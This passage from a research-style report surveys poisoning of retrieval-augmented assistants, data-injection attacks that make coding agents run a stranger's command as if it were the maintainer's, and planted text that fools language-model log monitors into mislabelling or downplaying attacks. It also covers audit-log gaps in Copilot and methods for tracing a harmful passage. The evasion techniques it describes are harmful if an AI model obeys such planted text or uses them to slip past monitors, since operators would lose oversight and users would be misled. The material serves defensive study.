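CamoDocs avoids one signature but introduces another, because its passages have an average perplexity of about 401 and a reader would notice brand names such as Skype and Snapchat scattered through a paragraph about a rock album. Jung and colleagues report that a perplexity filter didn't stop it, but they set the threshold at the highest value among benign passages, which works out to roughly 20,000. A filter set anywhere near Qian's threshold of 50 would probably catch most CamoDocs passages, with some false alarms.

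DirtyRAG describes an attack designed to work without knowing users' questions in advance, so it has no exact question to copy. The paper reports that the attack can carry any message the attacker chooses and remains robust against standard defences.

### Text that imitates trusted data

Agent data injection avoids command scanners in a different way, by exploiting a distinction within the data an agent receives. Choi and colleagues write this data as D = (D_T, D_U), separate from the model's instructions, I. D_T is trusted data, which the tool or agent generates, such as an email's sender address or the name of the tool that ran. D_U is untrusted data, which outsiders can write, such as the email's subject and body.

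In any indirect prompt injection, the attacker adds some text D_A to the untrusted part, written D_U ‖ D_A. The two kinds of attack differ in what the model takes that text to be. If the attacker injects an instruction, the model treats the text as part of its instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

If the attacker injects data, the model treats the text as part of the trusted data:

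LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker writes in the same place each time. The sign ≈ means the model's output is almost the same in both situations. In the second equation, the instructions I are unchanged, so the agent carries on with the user's task.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error using only advice from the project's maintainer. The agent fetches the discussion from GitHub, where each comment is labelled with its author's name and role. One comment, from a stranger, contains text that looks to the model like another comment from the maintainer, recommending a command. The agent runs the command. It has done what the developer asked, except that the advice came from an attacker. Choi and colleagues showed that this attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked for the user's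 approval first, but they described the command as the maintainer's fix, so a user would probably have agreed.

The attack works because a model infers where one record ends and the next begins, while ordinary software follows exact rules. A program can correctly store the comment as one piece of text, and the model may still treat it as two. In tests of six models on JSON, a common format for structured data, between 31.3% and 43.3% of such attempts succeeded.

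Choi and colleagues then compared the two kinds of attack on an agent built on GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces with email, banking and shared files. Injected instructions succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of attempts, depending on the defence. The defences made little difference, since the rate was already 0.2% without them. OpenAI had apparently trained the model to resist such commands. Injected data succeeded in 49.1% of attempts without added defences and in 50.0% with Prompt Guard, which flagged none of the 108 attacks.

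A second scanner checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through because the actions did match. It referred the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one, so the reviewer would have had misleading information in the other 13 cases.

Defences that don't depend on spotting suspicious text did better:

| Defence | Data injection success | Ordinary tasks completed |
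| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict provenance tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Provenance tracking labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label on anything the model derives from it. The system can then block an action that depends on a stranger's text, however convincing that text is. The strict mode of a system called CaMeL also tracks indirect influence, such as a stranger's text affecting which step the agent takes next. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. A looser mode let 23.1% of attacks through, partly because of a bug that dropped the labels when the model extracted values from a tool's results. Fixing the bug might improve that result.

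A company might accept that cost for an agent that pays invoices, but hardly for one that answers questions about returns.

Removing the punctuation that makes text look like a separate record also worked, but it reduced accuracy on harmless requests. In the JSON tests, the attack success rate fell to 3% or less, while accuracy on harmless requests fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. Genuine comments and emails contain web addresses and file paths that need the same punctuation.

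### True and false updates can look the same

Suppose the returns page changes to: "From 1 March, customers have 90 days to return a product. This replaces the earlier limit of 30 days." The company might have written this after changing its policy, or an attacker might have written the same words. A scanner that receives only the text has to give both versions the same score. It must either let the false update through or block the true one, which would leave the assistant giving customers the old limit. More training examples can't help, because the two texts are identical.

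Attackers already write planted passages in the form of corrections. Kumar and Sahaym point out that the CorruptRAG attack uses text claiming "the latest data confirms" its false answer, and that AuthChain adds timestamps and signs of authority. In a third attack, Purpose, the planted text is written as an update that contradicts nothing. These features are also common in honest corrections.

The argument applies only to text that an honest author could just as well have written. Many attackers will be less careful, so a scanner can still be worth running. A scanner can also use knowledge from outside the text. Qian found that the attack tended to fail on well-established constants, such as the speed of light, because the answering model stuck to what it had learned in training. A scanner built on a similar model could reject a page with the wrong value. But companies use retrieval largely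 for facts that a model can't have learned in training, such as this month's returns policy, and the scanner has nothing to check those facts against.

To tell the two updates apart, the company needs to know who made each change and whether that person was authorized to make it. Even this fails if the attacker has taken over a policy team account. Kumar and Sahaym explicitly say their filters are not meant to catch that case, a fluent falsehood from a legitimate source.

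### Traces of winning retrieval

A defender can reply that a planted passage must also win retrieval, and that the effort may leave traces. A copied question is one. Another comes from geometry, since passages that are all close to the same question must also be fairly close to each other. Jung and colleagues prove this with a short identity:

mean ‖xⱼ − q‖² = mean ‖xⱼ − c‖² + ‖c − q‖²

Here q is the question's vector, each xⱼ is the vector of one planted passage, and c is the average of the xⱼ. The left side is the passages' average squared distance from the question. The first term on the right measures how widely the passages scatter around c. The last term can't be negative, so the scatter can't exceed the average squared distance from the question. If that average is 0.2, the scatter is at most 0.2.

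TrustRAG, a published defence, uses this by grouping the retrieved passages and removing groups that are too tightly packed. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on PoisonedRAG's passages after deleting the copied questions. With ten retrieved passages at a time, it removed 98% of the planted ones and 12% of the clean ones. With five, it removed 85% of the planted ones and 8% of the clean ones. The perplexity filter caught none of these trimmed passages, so the reply is a strong one. It doesn't refute the argument about updates, though, because TrustRAG compares passages with each other rather than judging each text alone.

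TrustRAG's detection method depends on the attacker planting several similar passages. In Jung and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, CorruptRAG succeeded 30.0% of the time against TrustRAG with one planted passage per question, but only 8.3% with ten, because a single passage has no similar passages to be grouped with. CamoDocs, which makes its passages as dissimilar as it can, succeeded 29.1% of the time with ten, compared with 8.2% for PoisonedRAG.

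Genuine passages cluster too, since the identity holds for any set of passages. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned about in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved passages, and the share of correct answers fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. On HotpotQA it removed only 13%, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. The model could also answer 37.2% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents, so losing a few mattered less. Questions about a company's returns policy are more like those in NeoQA, because the model needs the retrieved documents to answer them.

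An attacker who only changes "30" to "90" on the existing returns page, which already ranks well, may leave no such traces. A burst of similar new pages might attract attention, but editing one page wouldn't create a burst.

### Scanners built on language models

A scanner built on a language model has to process the attacker's text to judge it, so the text can influence the verdict. For example, a planted returns page could include a note claiming that the policy team has already approved the page.

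The clearest evidence comes from network security, where companies use language models to analyze logs of traffic to their systems. Outsiders write parts of those logs, because the software records the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Spreading a command across several entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it, worked 76.4% of the time. A combination of input filtering, stronger instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

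In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how different kinds of planted text affected one older model, GPT-4o-mini. They used synthetic logs, with 120 malicious entries in each condition. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never caused the model to label an attack harmless, but a false claim to speak for the security team did so for 68% of the malicious entries. This fell to 15% when the researchers told the model that the log fields were untrusted data and marked where each field began and ended. When they also restricted the output to a few fixed labels, the rate rose to 33%, so adding a defence doesn't always help.

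Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict, distorted 96% of summaries without defences. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, without explicitly labelling it benign. Pandey and Bhujang note that a monitor checking only for false "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of them. Across all their tests, the average attack success rate was 26.6% without defences and 11.8% with the strongest. These averages are lower than Karanjai and colleagues' 83.4% partly because they include plain commands and fake encoded text, which almost always failed.

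## What retrieval logs record and what they leave out

Suppose the customer tries to return her product on day 60, the shop refuses, and she shows a screenshot of the assistant telling her she had 90 days. The company checks its logs to find out why the answer was wrong. Up to three logs cover her question: the application's own log, a more detailed record of the search and, if the assistant runs on a product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an audit log that the vendor keeps.

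The application log is the simplest. Its entry for her question might be a single line:

```
10:42:07  chat request  status=200  search=ok  results=3  time=1.9s
```

Status 200 is the standard web code for a successful request. Lines like this help engineers find crashes and slow responses, but this one would look the same whether or not the planted page was among the three results.

Some companies instead log at a gateway, a service through which all their calls to AI models pass. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that a gateway can record only the traffic that goes through it, so it misses any search the application runs itself. A gateway that stores complete prompts will have the text of the retrieved passages, but not the documents' identifiers or scores unless the application wrote them into the prompt.

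### The retrieval span

Tracing software gives more detail. It follows a request through the system and writes a record, called a span, for each step, such as a search or a call to the model. Many developers name the fields in these records according to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose conventions let different monitoring tools read the same data. According to Greptime (2026), the project added a retrieval span in version 1.40 of the conventions.

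OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what the span should contain. These are the fields that matter most here:

| Field | When the span should include it | Value for the returns question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation name | Always | retrieval |
| Error type | If the search ended in an error | (absent) |
| Data source identifier | When applicable | help-pages |
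| Query text | Only if the operator opts in | how long do I have to return a product |
| Retrieved documents | Only if the operator opts in | identifiers and scores |

The operation name is the only field that every retrieval span must have. If the operator turns on the list of documents, each entry should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. The conventions don't require the document's text, author or date.

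The two invented records below show what this means in practice. The assistant retrieves three passages per question, and the operator has turned on both optional fields. Before the attack, the span contains:

```
operation:    retrieval
data source:  help-pages
query:        how long do I have to return a product
documents:    doc_342   0.81
              doc_207   0.79
              doc_118   0.77
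```

After the attack, it contains:

```
operation:    retrieval
data source:  help-pages
query:        how long do I have to return a product
documents:    doc_342   0.81
              doc_207   0.79
              doc_905   0.78
```

Document 342 explains how to pack a return, 207 is about receipts, 118 is the official policy with the 30-day limit, and 905 is the planted page. The records differ in one identifier and one score. An engineer who saw only the second record would have no reason to look closer, because 905 and its score of 0.78 both look ordinary. The list includes only the top three results, so it omits document 118, which came fourth, 0.01 behind the planted page.

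With the default settings, the span would omit the query and the documents, and the two records would be identical apart from their times and request numbers. Even with everything turned on, they could be identical if the attacker had edited document 118 instead of adding a page, because many systems would have kept the same identifier and replacing "30" with "90" would hardly have changed the score.

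Even the optional fields can be ambiguous. The identifier refers to a document, but retrievers usually return passages, so an entry for a 40-page policy manual may not show which part the model received. The conventions don't fix a scale for the "relevance score", and in a system that reranks its results, the score could come from the vector search or the reranker. OpenTelemetry defines the recommended field "top_k" as a sampling setting, which normally means the number of candidate tokens a model chooses among when it generates text, but a reader could easily mistake it for the number of passages retrieved.

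These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for its AI conventions in May, and Wang reports that the project moved the definitions there in June. As of 21 August, the conventions were still labelled as in development and the repository had no official release. The entry for retrieved documents in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* reference, which now directs readers to the new repository, still specifies only an identifier and a score. Software that follows an older version may record something else, so a company needs to check the spans its own system writes.

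### Why operators leave the text out

OpenTelemetry advises software makers not to record a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately from access to operational data. It also makes recording the retrieval query and documents optional. The only reason it gives for this is that the query may contain sensitive information, but the same concerns apply.

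Storage is probably the weakest reason not to log the retrieved passages for an assistant like the one in the example. Five passages of 800 tokens each come to about 16,000 characters. At 100,000 questions a day, that is 1.6 gigabytes a day, or nearly 600 a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Identifiers and scores alone would take about a hundredth of that space. Logs grow faster for agents, because an agent normally resends its whole context to the model at every step. A log of every input from a 20-step task could contain the same retrieved email 20 times. Services that index logs for searching also charge far more than a disk costs.

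Privacy is the harder problem. Customers type names, order numbers and sometimes medical details into chat windows. The retrieved passages can be even more sensitive, since an assistant for employees may fetch salary reviews or legal advice. If the log stores that text, engineers who read it to fix slow searches can see the contents of files they don't have permission to open. When someone asks the company to delete her data, the company also has to find the copies in the logs.

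Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave. If a log lists the files that an assistant consulted, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant. A company can therefore have a legal reason to record less, even though its security team wants more.

OpenTelemetry's compromise for live systems is to store the content elsewhere, under stricter access rules, and put only a reference to it in the span. This seems right for retrieved passages too, although the document still lists a common way of recording such references as a to-do. Capturing the text is not technically hard either. *Semantic Conventions* from TruLens, a tool for evaluating AI applications, includes fields for both the query and the retrieved text, and a developer can fill them with a few lines of code.

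Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the company keeps one trace in 100 at random, there is a 99% chance that it has no span for this customer's question. If the planted page changed 20 answers before anyone complained, there is an 18% chance that the company has a trace of at least one (1 − 0.99^20). Some tracing systems always keep requests that fail or run slowly, but a request that produces a manipulated answer usually does neither. OpenTelemetry recommends that any component that saves content to outside storage should run whether or not the system keeps the span, which would preserve the content even when the span is dropped.

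### What "successful retrieval" means

An operator's dashboard might show that 99.9% of retrievals succeeded last month, meaning that the searches ran and returned something without an error. A search counts as a success even if it returned a planted page, an outdated page, or a blocker document that makes a model refuse to answer. Mail servers similarly record a fraudulent email as delivered, but nobody takes "delivered" to mean the email is legitimate. The retrieval figure is easier to misread because people also use "successful retrieval" to mean that the system found the right information.

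The log also lists only the passages that ranked in the top k. A retriever may score thousands of passages to find three, and the span records only those three, so it omits the document that the planted page displaced. In the example, the most useful fact for an investigator is that the official policy, document 118, came fourth. This explains why the model wasn't given the 30-day limit, which would have contradicted the 90-day one. She could work this out from the log only if she already knew that document 118 should have been there.

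The log also omits pages that just miss the top three. Suppose the planted page had spent its first week in fourth place for most questions about returns. It would have caused no wrong answers that week, but a slightly different wording of a customer's question could have moved it into the top three at any time. If the log had included fourth place, the company could have noticed the page a week earlier.

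The same gap hides an attacker's failures. If he uploads six versions of the page over a month and only the last ranks highly enough to be retrieved, the retrieval log contains only that version. The document system may have recorded all six uploads, but among hundreds of routine edits they would look like ordinary changes to a help page. If an attempt fails because the model ignores the retrieved passage, the span and the answer both look normal. An operator who counts attacks from her retrieval logs will therefore count mostly those that worked, and she can't calculate a success rate because she doesn't know how many attempts there were.

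Even for the passages in the list, the trace leaves out the text as it stood when the customer asked and who wrote it. An identifier points to the document's current text, so if the attacker restores the original wording before anyone investigates, document 118 will show 30 days and the company may conclude that the model made up the 90. The document system's edit history may have both, but only if the system keeps old versions, and someone has to match its times with those in the trace. If the passage came from a web page, someone else holds that history.

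Some tools, such as OpenAI's file search, rewrite the question before searching, so a span or log that contains only one version of the question is incomplete. An investigator needs the rewritten query to see what the retriever looked for, and the customer's own words to see how they led to the planted page.

### Logs that vendors provide

Large AI providers offer more than the minimal span. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews what four of them (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) provide for governing AI systems in use. One of the 20 mechanisms in the review is retrieval-provenance logging, which Ansari defines as a record of the documents retrieved, the content from each that reached the model, and the citations in the answer. Recording the retrieved documents separately from the content that reached the model is useful because some systems drop or shorten passages after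 the search.

All four providers had products for this, so Ansari rated the mechanism "currently deployable". That rating means only that a large vendor already uses the underlying technology. Ansari also rated the mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as user or deployer. It was adequate against none, partly effective against four and inadequate against two. The other six didn't apply.

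One reason is that none of the four makes these records tamper-evident, so a later change to a record could go undetected. Another is that the model writes the citations, which may be unfaithful, as Wallat and colleagues found. A citation in a log is therefore weaker evidence than a record of what the retriever returned.

Microsoft's audit log for Copilot is mainly meant for companies to check who has had access to which information. According to Microsoft, each entry identifies the user, the time and the application, and lists the files, emails or sites that Copilot used for the answer. For each source, it can give a name, a location, a confidentiality label and an action such as "Read". The fields in the November 2025 documentation don't include a passage's text, rank or score. The question and answer appear only as message numbers, although Office 365 for IT Pros found that a separate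 compliance record in the user's mailbox contains the interaction itself.

If the returns assistant ran on Copilot, the log entry for the customer's question might list "Returns-update.docx" with the action "Read". The filename is more helpful than "doc_905" because a person might wonder why there is an update. But the log's designers were concerned with leaks of confidential information, and they would expect to see an employee reading an ordinary policy file.

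### The Copilot audit gap

Audit logs can omit files that the software has read. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who was testing a feature for the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log listing it. He could cause this deliberately by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. He wrote in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that this worked with any file, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read company documents through Copilot without leaving a record.

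Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and on 2 August Microsoft told him that the complete fix would arrive on 17 August. After his article appeared, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record now included the files. This was only one test on one system, but it used the kind of request that had caused the problem.

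Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether to tell customers. The only account of Microsoft's reasoning here is Korman's. He wrote that Microsoft at first declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, because it would update Copilot automatically and customers didn't need to do anything. When he objected that this wasn't Microsoft's written policy, Microsoft said it had issued no CVE because it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman accepts that the second explanation matches Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong.

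Korman has the better argument, because the update protected customers from then on but couldn't fill in entries that Copilot had never written. A company investigating an incident from June 2025 needs to know that Copilot may have accessed a file even if the log doesn't show it. Korman is less convincing on how common the gap was. He wrote that any organisation with Copilot licences probably had a wrong audit log, but his evidence was that he had found the problem by accident, and he gave no rate. He later added that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same flaw a year earlier.

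When Copilot's answer contained no link to a file, the log didn't record the file, which suggests that audit entries depended on the references in the answer rather than on what Copilot read. If so, anything that removed the reference could also have removed the evidence. Korman describes only requests that a user typed, so the case doesn't show that a planted document could have caused the same omission. It does show why a system should log a passage when the retriever returns it, before the answer is written.

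### Missing records in Copilot Studio

A second Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, had logging gaps at about the same time. Companies use it to build their own agents, and Microsoft's documentation listed the administrative actions that its audit log should record. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a simple test of that list. The researchers, whose employer sells monitoring software, created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log.

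Four kinds of action were missing:

- changing how the agent checks users' identities
- changing its connection to App Insights, a service that can store its conversations
- sharing the agent with other people in the company
- publishing a new version

Datadog reported this on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important" and had fixed it by 5 October. Datadog confirmed that all four actions appeared. When the researchers repeated the test in November, the identity and App Insights changes were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix over the winter, and one of the two then appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

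One of these actions affects whether a record of the conversation exists, although none of them is a retrieval. Suppose an investigator looks for the chat in which the agent gave the 90-day answer and finds nothing stored for that week. Normally she could check whether somebody had switched off storage. If that change wasn't logged, she can't tell whether the chat never took place or the agent had stopped saving chats. Copilot also doesn't write its usual interaction record for users who haven't signed in. Datadog describes what somebody with editing rights over an agent could have done, but reports no case of anyone doing it.

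Korman and Datadog both found missing log entries by performing an action and then looking for its record. A company can test its own assistant the same way by adding a harmless page about an invented product, asking a question that only this page answers, and checking which of its logs mention the page. One test isn't enough, because two of Datadog's four events went missing again within weeks of the fix.

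### When memory separates the cause from the effect

In the cases so far, the planted page and the wrong answer appear in the same request, so a complete trace of that request would contain both. But an agent with memory can store the planted text in one session and act on it in another. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, notes that poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. By then, checking the current prompt doesn't help, because the harmful text is already in memory.

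Suppose the returns assistant keeps notes on what it learns from conversations. On 3 March someone tells it that the shop now accepts returns for 90 days, and it saves a note. On 20 May a different customer asks about returns, and the assistant finds the note. The log might contain these two lines, 78 days and many thousands of entries apart:

```
3 March   session 071   write to memory   ok   note_5521
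20 May    session 944   search memory     ok   note_5521   0.83
```

Both operations succeeded. An investigator can trace the May answer back to the March write only because both log lines include the same note number. If the system logs the write without that number, she can't make that connection. OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier doesn't help, because it links messages within a single conversation, and the write and the answer occurred in separate ones. According to Wang, the newer conventions also cover memory operations, which at least gives developers standard names for the two steps.

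The March records may also have expired. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for some models. A company can keep its own logs for longer than these providers do, but one that chose 30 days to protect customers' privacy would have deleted the March session seven weeks before the May complaint.

A record of who wrote the note could also mislead, because it would name the assistant rather than the person who made the claim. Agents usually store a summary instead of the original message, and some later merge several notes into one. Ding and colleagues observe that a summary can preserve the facts well and still lose their sources. A useful memory log would therefore have to make the claim traceable through each rewriting to the person who first made it.

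Patlan and colleagues' attack on ElizaOS, which redirected another user's transfer, had this structure. The researchers also built a benchmark to compare attacks through stored text with attacks through the current prompt. It has more than 150 tasks for agents that handle cryptocurrency, such as transfers and trades, and over 500 attacks. The models they tested were significantly more vulnerable to the attacks through stored text, probably because a model treats its stored history as a record of what has already happened and so is less likely to check it. Defences against prompt injection gave only limited protection once the stored context was corrupt. Fine-tuning the model to resist such attacks helped much more, at least on single-step tasks. For an operator, then, the attacks that succeed more often are also the ones whose evidence is split between sessions.

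Researchers have studied how to audit an agent's use of stored information less than how to retrieve that information. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified in their survey, 269 dealt with retrieval, 88 with auditing, and only 27 with undoing the effects of a bad record. They call the work on auditing sparse, and shallow where it exists. The counts are rough, because a work could fall into several categories and the survey was meant to map the field rather than cover it completely. But small classification errors can't explain a three-to-one ratio between retrieval and auditing. Ding and colleagues also argue that auditing fails because no later method can recover a note's origin if the system didn't save it when writing the note.

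### A record that would be enough

A company that wanted to explain the 90-day answer could log the following for each question:

| What to log | What it would show in the returns case |
| --- | --- |
| The customer's question and the query the retriever received | Whether rewriting the question changed the search |
| A hash of each passage, with the text stored separately | The exact words the system retrieved, even if the page has changed since |
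| The document's version and the time of its last change | That document 905 was two days old |
| The account that wrote it and how it entered the corpus | Who to ask, or whose account to check |
| Rank and score, including candidates below the cut-off | That the official policy came fourth, 0.01 behind |
| The passages that finally reached the model | Whether a later step removed or shortened any |
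| For a stored note, the session and message it came from | Where the claim first appeared |

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a text, and changing even one character produces a different string. If the attacker edited document 118, its identifier would stay the same but its hash would change, so the hashes in the two invented spans would differ. The hash can't be turned back into the text, so the company also has to save each version of a passage once, in a separate store with its own access rules. This takes much less space than copying the text into every span. If each hash takes 32 bytes, as one common type does, and the system retrieves five passages for each of 100,000 questions a day, the hashes would add about 16 megabytes a day.

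Logging candidates below the cut-off also adds little overhead. The system can retrieve 20 passages, record them all and give the model only the first three. An attacker who planted enough pages could push the official policy out of the first 20 too, but the log would then contain a long run of new documents on the same subject, which would itself be suspicious.

Most of this information already exists in the company, but in separate systems. The document system has the edit history, the search index has the scores and the tracing software has the times. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) illustrate the same problem with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. They write that in many real deployments, the records needed to investigate such a case are scattered across configuration files, development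 tools and email threads. They propose a single chronological record that tracks versions of prompts, retrieval indexes and safety rules, with the time of each change and the person responsible. It would also include approvals, so the company could see who agreed to a new returns page as well as who uploaded it.

Ojewale and colleagues want that record to be tamper-evident. One common method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. This would address one of the weaknesses Ansari found in the vendors' products. It wouldn't have helped with Copilot, though, because the chain can only protect entries that the software wrote.

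The table also applies only to a corpus that the company controls. When an assistant searches the open web, the company can save the address and text of each page and the time it was fetched. But the company usually can't learn who wrote the page, when it last changed or what the search engine ranked just below it. Even for internal documents, the writer named in the log may be an automatic import that copies files from another system, or an employee whose password somebody stole.

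Even with every row filled in, the record wouldn't establish that the planted page caused the answer. It would show only that document 905 was in the context and that the assistant's answer then gave 90 days. That figure might have come from a 90-day warranty mentioned in document 207, the page about receipts, and been mistaken for the return period, or it might have come from other shops' policies in the model's training data. The company wants to know the page's influence, which is how much the answer would have changed if the page had been absent. The log describes only the request that took place, with the page present, so the company would have to ask the question again without the page.

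## Testing a passage's influence by removing it

The simplest way to test whether the planted page caused the wrong answer is to ask the question again without it. If the assistant now says "30 days", the page probably mattered. But one repeat is a crude test, since the answer might have changed by chance, or stayed the same with the model much less sure of it. A finer test compares how probable the original answer is with and without the passage:

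influence of T = log P(A | Q, all passages) − log P(A | Q, all passages except T)

Q is the question, A is the answer the assistant gave, and T is one passage. Suppose the model gives "90 days" a probability of 0.90 when document 905 is in the context and 0.05 when it isn't. The influence of document 905 is then ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.89. A score near zero means that removing the passage barely changes the answer's probability. A negative score means that the passage made the answer less likely, as the official 30-day page probably would if it were in the context.

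To compute the score, the software gives the model the context followed by the finished answer, so the model doesn't write a new one. The software reads the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it, and adds up the logarithms. It then deletes the passage from the context and repeats the calculation with the same answer.

If an answer makes several claims, the software should score only the one in question. For example, if the answer is "You can return the product within 90 days. Bring your receipt", a score for the whole answer would mix the effect of the planted page with that of the page about receipts. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid this by scoring a chosen phrase while keeping the earlier words of the answer in place. They call the method contributive attribution because it is a search for text that caused a statement. A groundedness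 check does corroborative attribution, which is a search for text that supports the statement.

The calculation requires a model that reports the probability of text supplied to it. A company that runs an open model can get these numbers, but *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial services typically don't provide them. A company that relies on such a service can use a smaller open model as a stand-in, or compare the wording of the answers with and without the passage. It can also ask the question 20 times each way and count how often each answer appears, which would reveal a drop in an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10, but not one from 0.90 to 0.88.

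The result also depends on where the company removes the page from. Document 905 pushed the official policy into fourth place, so deleting 905 from the context leaves two passages that don't mention the return period. Deleting it from the index and searching again would bring the official policy into the top three. The second test measures the harm more fully, because the planted page both supplied a false number and displaced the true one. The methods below delete or alter text in the context, so they measure only the effect of the false number.

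### When planted passages back each other up

Removing one passage at a time, known as leave-one-out, can fail badly if an attacker plants more than one. Suppose two planted pages both say 90 days:

| Planted pages in the context | Probability of "90 days" |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 0.90 |
| Either one alone | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing only one page gives that page an influence of log(0.90 / 0.88), about 0.02. Removing both gives the pair an influence of log(0.90 / 0.10), about 2.20. Leave-one-out would therefore make each page seem unimportant, although together they produced the answer.

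In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) retrieved 50 passages per question, including five planted using the PoisonedRAG attack, and used each method to pick the five most influential. On Natural Questions, leave-one-out found only 24% of the planted passages.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the problem. The idea is to add the passages to the context one by one, in every possible order, and average how much each one raises the answer's log probability when it arrives:

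φ(T) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {T}) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every subset R of the other passages. There are n passages in total, |R| is the number in R, and v(R) is the log probability of the answer when the context contains only the passages in R. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in R come before T.

If everything else stays in the context, the two planted pages can be added in only two orders. Whichever page is added first raises the log probability by log(0.88 / 0.10), or about 2.17, and the second raises it by about 0.02. Each page comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of the two increases, about 1.10. The two values add up to about 2.20, the influence of the pair.

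The drawback is the amount of computation required. For ten passages, leave-one-out needs 11 evaluations, one with every passage present and one for each removal. Exact Shapley values need the answer's probability for every subset of the passages, which means 1,024 subsets for ten passages and more than a quadrillion for fifty.

### Cheaper ways to search

ContextCite, an early attempt to reduce the computation, repeatedly removes a random half or so of the context's sentences, giving each an even chance of staying, and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the answer's log-odds from which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, so they fit the model to push most weights to zero. In one example, 32 random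 selections were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Random removal also helps when the two planted pages are redundant. About a quarter of the selections will omit both, so the data used to fit the model will show how far the probability falls without them.

TracLLM searches in groups. If it is looking for the five most influential of 200 passages, it proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the passages into eight groups of 25.
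2. It scores each group as if it were a single passage.
3. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It halves each remaining group and repeats the scoring until five single passages are left.

The search takes six rounds. It works because a group should score highly if even one of its passages contributed to the answer. TracLLM runs the search three times, scoring the groups differently each time: by Shapley values from a sample of random orders, by leave-one-out, and by testing each group alone. Each run produces a top five, and a passage's final score is the highest it received in any run. In the Shapley run, TracLLM averages only the top fifth of a group's contributions across the sampled orders, because some passages matter only when another is already present.

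Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases, when the answer needs all of them and when any one of them is enough. The proof assumes that the Shapley values are exact and that the search looks for at least as many passages as are responsible.

They compared the methods on Natural Questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and a server with four A100 graphics processors:

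| Method | Planted passages found | Seconds per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 32.5 |
| Shapley values from ten random orders | 82% | 152.2 |
| ContextCite with 500 random selections | 83% | 179.5 |
| Each passage alone | 87% | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 |

TracLLM found 80% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO. Its speed advantage was clearer on long documents containing hidden commands, where it took 6 to 11 minutes per answer, compared with 28 to 71 minutes for Shapley values from 20 random orders, which were about as accurate.

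Removing the passages that TracLLM identified also stopped most attacks. On Natural Questions, with three planted passages per question, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 50% to 7%. That is close to the 5% of cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer without an attack. In two jamming tests, TracLLM identified every blocker document, and removing the passages it identified cut the success rate to zero.

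A customer can't wait two minutes for each answer, so Wang and colleagues propose TracLLM for investigating answers that someone has already reported as wrong. (It searches only the passages in the context; searching the rest of the corpus after a complaint is a separate task.)

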